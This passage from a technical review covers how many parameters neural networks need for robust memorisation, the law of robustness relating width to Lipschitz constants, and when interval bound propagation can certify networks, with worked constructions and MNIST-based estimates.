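| The same range, allowing a tiny error | n d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2) | 0.00000012 to 0.007 |
| Above 1/(5√d) | n d² ρ⁴ | Above 0.007 |

In the first range, robustness requires no extra parameters. Vardi and colleagues proved that √n parameters are enough for ordinary memorisation, up to logarithmic factors. A smaller number is not enough, because a ReLU network with P parameters can give arbitrary labels to at most about P² points.

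A network with so few parameters needs very precise weights. For 60,000 examples, √n is about 245, so the network has on the order of 245 parameters, and each needs a similar number of bits. That makes about 60,000 bits in total, or one per label if there are two classes. With 32-bit weights, a network of any architecture would need at least 1,875 parameters to store 60,000 random binary labels.

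The robust version projects the data to about log n dimensions, lays a grid over the projected data, numbers the cells and memorises one label for each number. This works if each example's perturbation ball lies inside a single cell. Along each coordinate, the grid can always be shifted so that no example is within 1/(3n) of a cell width from a boundary, because each example rules out at most 2/(3n) of the possible shifts and all n together rule out at most two-thirds. But this guaranteed distance shrinks like 1/n, which is why the radius must be so small.

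Larger balls inevitably include some that cross a cell boundary. The cell number jumps at the boundary, and a ReLU network can only approximate a jump because it is continuous. Kim and colleagues therefore let the network misclassify an arbitrarily small share of each ball. This is weaker than robust memorisation, because an attacker might look for the misclassified points. To avoid the error, Kim and colleagues add neurons with a discontinuous threshold activation. Avoiding it with ReLU neurons alone takes about n parameters, using the construction of Egosi and colleagues.

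At large radii, two arguments give lower bounds. When n is greater than d, the first requires a first layer of ρ²d neurons, which has about ρ²d² weights, or roughly 500,000 at ρ = 0.9 for MNIST's size. The second counts how many points a robust network must be able to label arbitrarily. Suppose two examples with opposite labels lie at opposite corners of a five-dimensional cube whose corners have coordinates of ±1. Half the distance between them is √5, so at ρ = 0.9 the balls around them have a radius of 2.01. Each of the five points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0 is at distance 2 from one of the two corners, so it lies in that corner's ball and must share its label. We can give the five points any labels we like by choosing the pair of corners and their labels. A network architecture that can robustly fit any two examples can therefore label these five points arbitrarily.

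This argument gives a general lower bound of about √(n/(1 − ρ²)) parameters. At ρ = 0.9, that is only 2.3 times as many as ordinary memorisation needs. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, had already obtained a bound of √(nd) for radii close enough to the maximum. Kim and colleagues show that the √(nd) bound holds from ρ = √(1 − 1/d), which is 0.9994 for MNIST.

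The total number of parameters is much less certain than the width. At ρ = 0.9, ignoring the omitted factors, the sufficient number is about 24 billion, almost 50,000 times the necessary one. The count also depends on whether parameters equal to zero are included. If they are not, n d ρ² parameters are enough, about 38 million here, and the bound from the first layer no longer applies because most of that layer's weights could be zero.

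### What a worst-case dataset leaves open

A real dataset can be much easier than the white-pixel one. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for every example of one class and 0 for every example of the other, and the closest pair differs only in that coordinate. Then one first-layer neuron that reads this coordinate is enough for every ρ below 1, regardless of n and d. The required width depends on how many directions the network needs to separate the classes, which d alone doesn't determine.

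If all the examples lie in a k-dimensional subspace, k + 6 neurons per layer are enough for any ρ below 1, even though the balls extend in all d dimensions. Projecting onto the subspace preserves the distances between examples and doesn't enlarge the balls, so the construction of Egosi and colleagues applies with k in place of d. For example, pixels that are black in every image don't add to the required width. Handwritten digits don't lie exactly in a small subspace, so how much this reduces the width they require has to be measured.

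The white-pixel dataset is also unusual because all d white-pixel images are at the minimum distance from the black one. In a real dataset, a few ambiguous or mislabelled images may set the minimum, while most pairs with different labels are much further apart. In the projection argument, a pair ten times as far apart as the closest has a cone only about a tenth as wide, which is easier to preserve. But the closest pair still sets the scale of ρ for the entire dataset, so one mislabelled near-duplicate can make the largest achievable radius tiny for every example, however wide the network is.

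None of these widths guarantees robustness on new examples, because memorisation doesn't constrain the network's output outside the balls. Li and colleagues prove that, for well-separated data with two classes, mild overparameterisation is enough for high robust accuracy on the training set, but low robust error on new data can require a network whose size is exponential in d. If the data lie on a curved surface of k dimensions, with k much smaller than d, a size exponential in k is enough.

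## How many neurons does a smooth fit to noisy labels need?

A network with one hidden layer needs roughly n neurons to fit random labels on n training examples smoothly, whatever the input dimension d. If the fit need not be smooth, about n/d neurons are enough. The requirement for a smooth fit, known as the law of robustness, is a lower bound on the width m, so it applies to every training method. It concerns smoothness everywhere, whereas robust memorisation requires smoothness only near the training points, which a deep network can achieve with d + 6 neurons per layer.

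### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

The Lipschitz constant L of a network f is the steepest rate at which its output can change:

L = the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖₂ over all pairs of different inputs

Moving an input by an ℓ2 distance r therefore changes the output by at most Lr. If the output at a training example is exactly +1 or −1, it keeps its sign at every point closer than 1/L, which is 0.2 for L = 5. A box of radius ε fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d, so the network is also robust on boxes with ε below 1/(L√d), which is about 0.007 for L = 5 and d = 784. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of work on certified robustness that constrains L for this reason.

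The labels fix the scale of the output, so a network can't lower L simply by shrinking its output.

### The conjecture

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, considered random inputs of length 1 with labels assigned by coin toss. In high dimensions, such inputs are nearly at right angles and about 1.4 apart. A smooth function through all the labels therefore exists, for example one with a separate bump around each example. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that a small network can't compute such a function. With high probability over the data, every two-layer network that fits the labels would have

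L ≥ c √(n/m)

for some constant c. With one neuron per example, the right-hand side is a constant. With n/d neurons, it is of order √d, so the radius 1/L is at most of order 1/√d.

They proved the conjecture only in special cases, such as when the dataset size n is close to the input dimension d. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) proved it for two-layer networks with bounded weights.

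### Counting functions when weights are bounded

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a more general law for networks of any depth with p parameters, as long as the weights grow at most polynomially with n and d. Up to logarithmic factors, and for a fixed number of layers, a network that fits noisy labels has

L ≥ √(nd/p)

A two-layer network has about md parameters, so this gives √(n/m) again.

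The proof first bounds the chance that a single fixed function fits the labels. On a high-dimensional sphere, the values of a function with Lipschitz constant L are rarely much more than L/√d from their average. The labels +1 and −1 are 2 apart, so at least one of them is 1 or more from that average, and the probability that the function is near that label is at most about exp(−d/L²). About half the examples have that label, so the chance that the function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²), up to a constant in the exponent.

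A network can represent many functions, and one of them might fit the noisy labels by chance. If N of these functions are essentially different, the probability that any of them fits is at most N exp(−nd/L²). With p bounded parameters, log N is about p, up to logarithmic factors, so a fit is unlikely unless p is at least nd/L². For two-layer networks, d drops out of the required number of neurons because the required number of parameters and the number of weights per neuron both grow in proportion to d.

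The bound on the weights matters because a single number with enough digits can encode a dataset. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that fits at least three-quarters of the labels with L of order d^1.5, for n up to 2^d/100. For d = 30 and n = 10 million, d^1.5 is about 160, while the law would give an L of about 17,000. The network's activation function is too complicated for them to describe explicitly.

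### Why kinks cannot cancel

Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the two-layer conjecture for ReLU networks with no bound on the weights, up to one logarithmic factor:

L ≥ c √( n / (m log(C m n d)) )

Here c and C are constants. The inequality holds with high probability for d ≥ 3. The network only needs a mean squared error of at most 1/2, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs zero.

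The counting argument fails when weights are unbounded, because infinitely many essentially different networks are then possible. Shmalo counts only networks with a small Lipschitz constant and shows that these networks can't make real use of huge weights.

The networks here have biases, so we can write each neuron as α ReLU(u·x − t), where u has length 1. The neuron is linear on either side of the hyperplane u·x = t, with a jump of α in slope, called its kink, at the hyperplane. If several neurons share a hyperplane, we can merge them into one, up to a linear term.

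We can pick a point on one neuron's hyperplane that lies on no other neuron's hyperplane. All the other neurons are linear near this point, so they can't cancel the kink. If we cross the hyperplane at a right angle, the network's slope changes by exactly α. The slopes before and after the crossing must both lie between −L and L, so |α| is at most 2L.

For example, the function 1,000,000 ReLU(x) − 1,000,000 ReLU(x − 0.001) is constant for x above 0.001, where the two slopes cancel, but its slope is a million between 0 and 0.001. Large coefficients can cancel without leaving a steep strip only if the neurons' kinks coincide, and then merging the neurons removes the large coefficients.

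On the unit sphere, the bound becomes |α|√(1 − t²) ≤ 2L. It fails on a circle (d = 2), where a kink is only two points and other neurons can have kinks at the same points. For d ≥ 3, all the merged coefficients are bounded in terms of L, and the number of essentially different functions is again finite. The rest of the proof follows Bubeck and Sellke.

The argument depends on the number of distinct hyperplanes, so duplicate neurons don't help. Shmalo proves a version with m replaced by the number of distinct kinks plus one, provided there are at most n kinks.

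The argument doesn't extend to smooth activations, because subtracting two slightly shifted copies of a smooth neuron and dividing by the shift η gives a smooth function even though the coefficients grow like 1/η. The original conjecture covers every activation with a finite Lipschitz constant, so it remains open in general. Shmalo proves it for all such activations at width 1, when n is large enough compared with d. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) still gives Shmalo's theorem, with its logarithmic factor, as the state of the two-layer conjecture.

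### A smooth network with two neurons per example

When m is close to n, the lower bound is nearly tight. Suppose all inputs have length 1 and |x_i·x_j| is at most 1/8 for every pair, so that the angles between them are between 83 and 97 degrees. Shmalo fits any labels between −1 and 1 with 2n neurons:

f(x) = Σ y_i b(x_i·x), summed over the examples i = 1, …, n

b(u) = 4 ReLU(u − 3/4) − 4 ReLU(u − 1)

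The function b is zero up to u = 3/4, rises to 1 at u = 1 and stays there. At the training input x_i, its own bump contributes y_i and the others contribute zero.

No two bumps overlap on the sphere. If x were in the bumps of both x_i and x_j, then (x_i + x_j)·x would exceed 3/2, but the length of x_i + x_j is at most √(2 + 1/4) = 3/2. The slope of f along the sphere is therefore at most the maximum slope of a single bump, which is no more than 4√(1 − (3/4)²) = √7 ≈ 2.65. Distances along the sphere are up to π/2 times as long as straight-line distances, so L is at most 4.16.

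This bound on L covers only inputs on the sphere, but a direct calculation also covers perturbations that leave it. A perturbation of length r lowers x_i·x by at most r and raises the other inner products to at most 1/8 + r. If r is below 1/4, the bump at x_i is still positive and the others are still zero, so the network is robust. This calculation doesn't show whether interval bounds can certify that robustness.

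On the sphere, x_i·x never exceeds 1, so the second neuron of each pair always outputs zero and n neurons are enough. Bubeck and colleagues had already given such a network, using 10 ReLU(x_i·x − 0.9) as the bump.

The limit of 1/8 is strict for data of ordinary dimension. At d = 784, about 65 random inputs tend to include a pair that exceeds it. The narrower bumps of Bubeck and colleagues don't overlap as long as the inner products are at most 0.62, which holds for random inputs of this dimension at any realistic n. One neuron per example is enough for any distinct inputs of length 1, but closer inputs need steeper bumps. If the smallest angle between two inputs is a, bumps that just touch have a slope of cot(a/4) along the sphere, which is 2.4 at 90 degrees and 23 at 10 degrees.

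### Fewer neurons than examples

We don't yet know whether two-layer networks can achieve L of order √(n/m) when m is far below n. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that they can, for a suitable activation, but their ReLU construction only achieves L of about n/m times a logarithm. It divides the examples into m groups of n/m, with the same label throughout each group, and assigns one neuron to each group. A weight vector w of length at most √(2n/m) can satisfy w·x = 1 on the group and |w·x| < 1/2 on all other examples. The neuron 2 ReLU(w·x − 1/2) then outputs 1 on its group and 0 on the rest. With 100 examples per neuron, the lower bound on L is of order 10, while the construction gives L of order 100.

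Experiments give some support for the conjectured rate. Bubeck and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 to 2,000 random examples and measured the steepest gradient at 1,000 random points. The steepest gradient grew roughly linearly with √(n/m). With n = 10,000, it stayed about constant as d increased when m = n, but grew in proportion to √d when m = 10n/d.

In a small check, Shmalo trained three networks with n = 192 and d = 24, using a penalty to keep L low. All three reached a mean squared error of about 0.13 to 0.15.

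| Width m | Measured L | √(n/m) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.52 | 2.83 | 1.95 |
| 96 | 4.88 | 1.41 | 3.45 |
| 384 | 4.75 | 0.71 | 6.72 |

L stays close to 5 as width increases 16-fold, although √(n/m) falls by a factor of four, so the results are consistent with the law but don't show that its rate is achievable. The measured values are also only lower bounds on L, since they come from gradients at about 6,000 points. The low dimension may partly explain the flat curve. Among 192 random points in 24 dimensions, the closest pair with opposite labels is typically about 0.8 apart, so an exact fit would need L of about 2.5 at any width.

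### Noisy labels, random inputs and a global constant

The law applies only to networks that fit noise. If the labels follow a simple rule, such as one pixel determining the class, a small and smooth network may fit them perfectly. Bubeck and Sellke therefore assume that the labels are partly random and that the training error is below the noise level. They point out that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large network.

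Fitting noise smoothly also does not help on new examples. If the labels are coin tosses, any network has an expected squared error of at least 1 on new data. On the training set, a bound from More and colleagues limits the robust squared error of an exact fit to (Lr)², which is only 0.17 for L = 4.16 and r = 0.1.

The inputs must also be spread out in many directions, so that smooth functions stay close to their averages. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, remove this assumption, but for bounded weights their lower bound falls to about √(n/p), without the factor d. They also prove a bound of order n^(1/d) for any number of parameters, but n^(1/d) is only 1.01 for 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions. Peter keeps the original rate for some distributions with heavier tails when p times a logarithm is at most about 61n. Beyond that, the bound weakens to about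 n√d/p, which implies only that a constant L requires about n√d parameters, not nd.

For real images, Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing d with a smaller effective dimension. If the effective dimension of MNIST is between 15 and 150, nd is about 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, partly because those experiments used ℓ∞ perturbations and measured accuracy on new images.

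A large Lipschitz constant doesn't prove that any training example is vulnerable, because the network may be steep only in the gaps between the balls. Even a small constant can understate robustness. In the network with 2n neurons, L guarantees the correct sign up to a distance of 0.24, but the sign stays correct up to 0.71 for perturbations along the sphere. The law therefore limits the radius that a global Lipschitz constant can certify, not the true robust radius.

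### Linear growth against high powers

To certify an ℓ2 radius r through its Lipschitz constant L, a network needs L ≤ 1/r. For random labels, the law then requires a width of order nr², up to a logarithmic factor. For perturbations in an ℓ2 ball, the dimension d affects this width only through the logarithm. If the perturbations lie in a box of radius ε, a ball that covers the box must have radius r = ε√d, so the required width is of order ndε².

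The widths that convergence proofs show to be sufficient grow much faster. In the theorem for interval bound propagation, m0 grows like n^8 d^3 when λ0 is fixed. For 1,000 orthogonal inputs in 1,000 dimensions and a 1% failure probability, m0 is about 10^42, even without its constant factor. The bump construction fits the same inputs smoothly with 2,000 neurons, but its weights are set by hand, and no theorem shows that gradient descent would find them.

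Dana and colleagues prove that standard training on nearly orthogonal inputs can succeed with a width that grows only like log n, far less than the law requires for a smooth fit. If the inputs are random and the labels are coin tosses, the law implies that L in such a network must grow like √n, up to logarithmic factors, so the certified radius shrinks like 1/√n.

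## Can interval bounds certify a network of modest width?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) can certify a network of modest width if the weights are set by hand. On nearly orthogonal data, it can certify every training example with one neuron per example. In a deep network, d + 4 neurons per layer are enough to certify any dataset, at any radius where the boxes around differently labelled examples don't touch. IBP still fails to certify many robust networks, mostly because of how their weights are arranged, and random weights are particularly bad.

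### One neuron per example

Shmalo's network has 2n neurons and one bump per example. It smoothly fits any labels on unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most 1/8 in absolute value. We can work out directly whether IBP can certify it.

Let t = ε‖x_i‖₁, the most a perturbation can change the inner product with x_i. Because x_i has length 1, t is at most ε√d. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and t is at most 1/4 for every example.

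In the box around x_i, the inner product u = x_i·x lies between 1 − t and 1 + t. The bump is 4 ReLU(u − 3/4) − 4 ReLU(u − 1), so the first neuron's interval is [1/4 − t, 1/4 + t] and the second's is [0, t]. For any other example x_j, the inner product x_j·x is at most 1/8 + 1/4. This is below 3/4, so that bump's neurons stay off and add nothing to the interval. The margins are therefore

IBP margin = 4(1/4 − t) − 4t = 1 − 8t

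true margin = 4(1/4 − t) = 1 − 4t

IBP certifies every training example for ε below 1/(8√d), while the same argument gives true robustness up to 1/(4√d). With d = 784, these radii are 0.0045 and 0.0089.

The factor of two comes from the second neuron in each pair. IBP combines the first neuron's value at u = 1 − t with the second neuron's value at u = 1 + t, although u can't have both values at once. Deleting the second neuron lets the output rise slightly above 1, which does no harm, and makes the IBP margin 1 − 4t, equal to the true margin. The network with n neurons therefore has twice the certified radius of the network with 2n. Lowering the threshold from 3/4 to 9/16, halfway between 1/8 and 1, extends the certified radius further, to 7/(16√d).

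These radii are a sizeable fraction of the largest radius any classifier could achieve. If every coordinate is ±1/√d, two different inputs are 2/√d apart in the ℓ∞ norm. The robustness ratio ρ is then 1/8 for the network with 2n neurons and 7/16 for the improved network with n neurons.

The thresholds matter because they stop the intervals of different neurons from adding up. Without thresholds, a network for orthogonal inputs of this kind, half with each label, could have one neuron ReLU(x_i·x) per example. In any example's box, the n/2 neurons with the opposite label each have the interval [0, t], so the IBP margin is 1 − t − nt/2. With 1,000 examples, t must be below 0.002 for the margin to be positive, compared with 1/4 for the thresholded network of the same width. The network in the convergence theorem has no bias terms and therefore no thresholds.

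For such data and radii, interval bounds don't require large polynomial widths. The far larger width in the convergence theorem must come from the difficulty of training, the theorem's more restricted architecture or the looseness of its proof.

### Any dataset, at any radius short of touching

For inputs that are closer together, we can use bumps shaped like boxes. Let D be the smallest ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled examples, let ε be below D/2, and let g = D − 2ε be the gap between the closest boxes with different labels. For each example x_i, define

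penalty_i(x) = (1/g) Σ_k [ReLU(x_k − x_ik − ε) + ReLU(x_ik − ε − x_k)]

bump_i(x) = ReLU(1 − penalty_i(x))

where k runs over the d coordinates. Each term measures how far x lies outside the box around x_i in one coordinate.

Throughout the box around x_i, both ReLUs are off in every coordinate, so IBP computes a penalty of 0 and a bump of 1. Any box with a different label lies at least g outside this box in some coordinate. Over that other box, IBP's lower bound on the penalty is at least 1, so the bump is 0. The network that sums y_i bump_i(x) over all examples therefore has a certified margin of at least 1 on every training example.

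This network has two hidden layers, with 2dn and n neurons. A deeper version can be much narrower by handling one coordinate of one example at a time, like the construction of Egosi and colleagues. Each layer needs d neurons to pass the input on, two for the current penalty terms, one for the penalty so far and one for the running output. Passing a number on unchanged doesn't widen its interval, so the certificate holds at any depth. For a dataset of MNIST's size, the deeper network has 788 neurons per layer and about 47 million layers.

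Some datasets require d first-layer neurons for robustness alone when the ratio is above 1/2. For these datasets, also requiring an IBP certificate adds at most four neurons per layer.

### Accurate bounds on every box

Baader and colleagues' universal approximation theorem covers all the boxes in a region, which is far more than the n boxes of a training set. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any error δ > 0, they construct a ReLU network whose IBP output on every box in the region is within δ of the true range of f on that box.

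The construction first cuts f horizontally into slices of height δ/2. For each slice, a sum of box-shaped bumps marks where f lies above the slice, and another ReLU caps the sum at 1 where bumps overlap. IBP is exact for a slice if the input box lies well inside or well outside the marked region, so only the few slices near the top and bottom of f's range on the box can add to the error.

The theorem gives no useful bound on size, and Baader and colleagues leave that question to future work. Each of their bumps takes the minimum of 2d numbers and needs 10d − 3 neurons. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) reduces this to 4d + 2 and extends the theorem to almost every activation function in use. But the number of bumps can be exponential in d. Even a grid that divides each coordinate only once contains 3^d boxes, because a box can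 cover the left half, the right half or the whole range of each coordinate. For d = 784, that is about 10^374.

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues also prove that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient method can construct such networks in general. A network can encode a logical formula so that the network's maximum output is high if some assignment satisfies the formula, and low otherwise. If we could quickly convert this network into one with accurate interval bounds, a single IBP pass would show whether the formula is satisfiable, which is NP-hard to determine. For outputs between 0 and 1, the problem is hard for every allowed error below 1/2. It becomes trivial at 1/2, because the answer "1/2" is then always close enough.

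Their result is about the time needed to build the network, but a small extension of the argument also gives a conditional lower bound on its size. If the formula has a switch for every possible clause, setting the switches selects any formula over the same variables. A single network with accurate bounds on every box could then decide whether any of these formulas is satisfiable with one IBP pass. If the size of such networks (including the digits of their weights) grew only polynomially with d, polynomial-size circuits could solve satisfiability, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. So for some functions, even some that a small network computes, accurate bounds on every box probably require a network of more than polynomial size. This is consistent with the small networks above, which need accurate bounds only on the training boxes.

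### A single hidden layer

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives a case where no amount of width helps. Points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on along a line, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly +1 or −1 at each point. For any radius α up to 1, no ReLU network with one hidden layer can be IBP-certified on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more such points, which is 13 points at α = 1/4. However, a network with one hidden layer and three neurons per point can be truly robust on the same data.

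The limit arises because a ReLU neuron, once switched on, stays on for all points further in the same direction. Between neighbouring points the output moves by 2 over a distance of 2, so its slope must alternate between at least +1 and at most −1. The network produces each reversal by adding neurons whose slopes partly cancel those of earlier neurons. IBP adds the absolute values of these slopes, so the intervals widen with every reversal. Some neurons may switch on towards the left and others towards the right, but with enough points, the interval at one end of the line must include zero.

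The theorem depends on requiring outputs of exactly ±1. Suppose we require only the correct sign and let the outputs be −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with straight lines between the points and a constant output to the left of the first. This takes one neuron per point. The intervals still widen, but the outputs grow just as fast. At the third point, the slopes of the active neurons add up to 102 in absolute value, so at α = 1/4 the IBP margin is 27 − 102/4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives a margin of at least 1.5 at every point, so IBP can certify any number of points at this radius. However, the output reaches about 1.6 million by the thirteenth point. The theorem therefore limits networks whose outputs have similar sizes, but it does not limit certification of labels in general.

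A second hidden layer removes the problem even for outputs of ±1. With box-shaped bumps, three neurons per point are enough to certify any number of these points at any α below 1, because the second ReLU reduces the interval of each distant bump to exactly zero.

Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit for ReLU networks of any width and depth. If the points −2, 0 and 2 have labels −1, +1 and −1, no single network can be IBP-certified on all three at every radius below 1. Continuity would force such a network to output zero at both −1 and 1. They prove that when two inputs have the same output, the IBP bounds on some smaller interval strictly between them include that output. The certificate for 0 therefore fails at some radius below 1.

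However, the network can be chosen to suit the radius. For any radius below 1, even 0.999, three neurons are enough, because they can form a box-shaped bump around the middle point. Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The result about three points seems a weak explanation, because it rules out only the limit in which the boxes touch, and in practice people certify a network at a fixed radius.

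### How random weights loosen the bounds

IBP may be able to certify a small network, but training starts from random weights, where wider networks have looser bounds relative to their true output range. Mao and colleagues measure this with the tightness τ, the size of the exact output interval divided by the size of the IBP interval.

Consider a linear network with one hidden layer of m neurons and no ReLU. Each path from an input coordinate through a hidden neuron to an output has a strength, which is the product of its two weights. The exact interval depends on the absolute value of the sum of these strengths, and the IBP interval depends on the sum of their absolute values. With random Gaussian weights, positive and negative strengths largely cancel, so the first grows like √m and the second like m. Mao and colleagues compute the ratio of the expected widths exactly:

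τ(m) = √π Γ((m + 1)/2) / (m Γ(m/2)) ≈ √(π/(2m))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For m = 500 the tightness is about 0.056, so the IBP interval is about 18 times too wide. Quadrupling the number of neurons halves the tightness.

ReLU switches off about half the neurons, which raises the tightness by a factor of about √2 in wide networks, at least for very small boxes. The convergence theorem's network has output weights of ±1 instead of Gaussian ones, and the same reasoning gives a tightness of √(2/m). At a width of m = 80,000 that is 1/200, which matches the gap found earlier between the IBP deficit and the true worst case for untrained networks.

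Depth has a stronger effect. In a random linear network with L layers of weights, τ is at most τ(k)^⌊L/2⌋, where k is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. With six layers and a narrowest width of 500, τ is at most 0.0002. The deep network built by hand avoids this drop in τ because its layers mostly copy numbers instead of mixing them.

### When interval bounds are exact

Mao and colleagues prove that, for linear networks with one hidden layer, IBP is exact if and only if no two paths from the same input coordinate to the same output coordinate have strengths of opposite sign. Nonnegative weights are sufficient for this but not necessary.

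The same condition explains the examples above. In the three-neuron network at the start, the first input coordinate reached the output with strength +2 through one neuron and −1 through another. Changing the weights removed this conflict and made the bound exact. In Shmalo's network, the two neurons in each pair have opposite signs, which halves the certified radius. Without the second neuron of each pair, only one neuron is active in each training box, so no conflict is possible.

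The condition can also restrict which functions a network can compute. Suppose a linear network has d inputs and d outputs, and all its weights and the entries of the matrix it computes are nonzero. If IBP is exact, the signs in one row and one column of that matrix determine all the others, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free. For example, when d = 2, IBP can't be exact for such a network if it computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, because three of the four signs are positive and the fourth would have to be positive too.

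Setting some weights to zero can avoid this problem. If one hidden neuron copies x₁ and another copies x₂, each input reaches each output by a single path, so IBP is exact for the sum and the difference. The same arrangement works for any linear map of d inputs if the hidden layer has d neurons. With fewer neurons, some inputs may have to share them, which can create conflicts.

### How IBP training tightens the bounds

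Removing conflicting paths, as in the three-neuron network, can lower the IBP loss without changing the network's outputs. IBP training therefore rewards weights without conflicts, which ordinary training does not.

Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for linear networks. They show that a small gradient step that lowers the difference between the IBP loss and the ordinary loss doesn't lower τ. The proof assumes that τ is the same for every input and output, and that weight changes affect the IBP widths proportionally much more than the exact widths. It doesn't cover the ordinary part of the loss, which could lower τ.

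Their experiments with ReLU networks show a large effect. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks, with IBP, and with SABR, which propagates only a small box chosen by an attack.

| Training | Tightness, ε = 2/255 | Tightness, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 0.950 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 0.977 |

A network can be robust without tight interval bounds if a stronger verifier checks it after training. At ε = 2/255, such a verifier certified 57.7% of test images for the network trained with SABR and 51.3% for the one trained with IBP, although the SABR network's bounds were far less tight. The constraints that make interval bounds exact also limit what the network can learn.

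### Why a narrow layer is a problem after training

IBP training can remove most of the looseness that width adds to interval bounds. Mao and colleagues found that quadrupling the width of one set of IBP-trained networks lowered tightness only from 0.871 to 0.803, whereas tightness would have halved in a random network. Training may not be able to fix the problem caused by a layer that is too narrow.

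To study this, Mao and colleagues consider d-dimensional data that lie in a random k-dimensional subspace. A linear network compresses each input to k numbers and then reconstructs it. Individual points come back perfectly, because k numbers are enough to describe them. Boxes don't, because their sides aren't aligned with the subspace. On average, the IBP box around the reconstructed point is wider than the input box by a factor of

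k (1/d + 2(d − 1)/(πd)) ≈ 0.64k

Even the smallest box that contains all the reconstructed points is wider than the input box, by a factor of about 0.8√k when d is much larger than k. With k = 100 and a large d, this factor is 8, while the IBP box is about 64 times as wide as the input box. The ratio of the two widths is τ(k), the same function as for random weights.

The intervals keep widening as the bottleneck width k increases. At k = d, however, the network can copy each coordinate through its own neuron, which leaves the box unchanged. The extra width helps only if training finds such weights. A random rotation of the coordinates with k = d still widens the IBP box by a factor of about 0.64d.

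The theorem is about reconstruction, and a classifier doesn't need to reconstruct its input. If the subspace lies along the coordinate axes, for example because most pixels are always black, k neurons can copy the coordinates that vary. But if the subspace is at an angle to the axes, the width needed to keep IBP intervals narrow can be much larger than the subspace's dimension.

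## How close are the guarantees to the widths that work?

The guarantees require far larger widths than those that work in practice. For the dataset Wang and colleagues used to test their theorem, the theorem requires about 10^41 neurons and allows each pixel to change by at most about 3 × 10^−24. In their experiment, networks with at most 80,000 neurons certified more than 95% of the training images at ε = 0.04. No published experiment seems to measure how the smallest width that works grows with n, d or ε, so the theorem's exponents appear to be untested.

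### The experiment with two digits

Wang and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to tell handwritten 2s from 5s. MNIST has 11,379 training images of these digits, each with 784 pixels. The widths ranged from 500 to 80,000, the most that one graphics card could hold in memory. They trained each network for 70 epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after every small batch of images. The perturbation radius stayed fixed throughout.

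At every width, IBP training ended with a higher error than standard training. Wang and colleagues describe the error at ε = 0.04 as still far from zero with 80,000 neurons. They give the errors only in a graph whose scale ends below 5%, so "far from zero" means a few per cent, or at most about 570 images. The graph also covers ε = 0.001, where they report no such difficulty.

A second graph plots the error for widths of 2,000 and 5,000 at radii from 0.04 to 0.2. The error climbs to nearly 50% as the radius grows. A network that labels every image "2" has a similar error, 47.6%, because it is certifiably robust on every 2 at any radius and wrong on every 5.

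### The theorem's numbers for the same images

With all constants, q and λ0 set to 1, the formulas give

m0 = n^8 d^3 ≈ 1.4 × 10^41

ε* = 1/(n^4 d^2.5) ≈ 3 × 10^−24

The width is more than 10^36 times that of the widest network in the experiment. The radius ε* is so small that adding it to a white pixel, which has value 1, changes nothing in double-precision arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers near 1 differ by about 10^−16.

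A λ0 larger than the 1 used here would reduce the width, but λ0 can't exceed the average diagonal entry of the Gram matrix. At such small radii, that average is half the average squared norm of the inputs, which is at most d/2 when coordinates are at most 1. Even λ0 = d, twice this limit, would remove only about 12 orders of magnitude and leave a width of 4 × 10^29.

Real digits have a norm of about 9.4, so λ0 is at most about 44, which removes fewer than seven orders of magnitude from the width. A failure probability of 10% adds four orders of magnitude, and the constant (8/c)² from the proof adds at least four more. With all three changes, the width is above 10^42 and the cap is still below 10^−24.

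The eighth power of n only partly explains why the guaranteed width is so large. For two digit images at right angles to each other, the same calculation gives several trillion neurons, although two well-chosen neurons can classify both images.

The proof is this loose partly because it only covers networks whose neurons each move by at most R, which is below 10^−13 for these 11,379 images. Certifying a typical digit at ε = 0.04 takes a movement of at least 1.2, so training worked even for networks that certify most of the images, which are far outside the region the proof covers.

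### Does the failure at ε = 0.04 confirm the cap?

Wang and colleagues read the result at ε = 0.04 as consistent with their theorem, which gives no guarantee above the cap at any width. It is consistent, but any result above the cap would be, so it is weak evidence for the theorem. The smaller radius, 0.001, is also above the cap, by a factor of about 3 × 10^20, so the cap can't explain why the two radii gave different results.

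The lack of a radius schedule is a more likely cause. When the radius was increased gradually during training, plain IBP in Wang's thesis certified most MNIST test images at ten times this radius, though with a deeper network and batch normalisation.

Attack-based training offers a cleaner comparison. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), Liu, Salzmann and colleagues trained small convolutional networks of several widths on MNIST at ε = 0.4. The narrow networks failed to converge with a fixed radius, but networks of the same widths reached competitive robust accuracy when the radius rose from zero during training. Warming up the learning rate instead did not give the same benefit.

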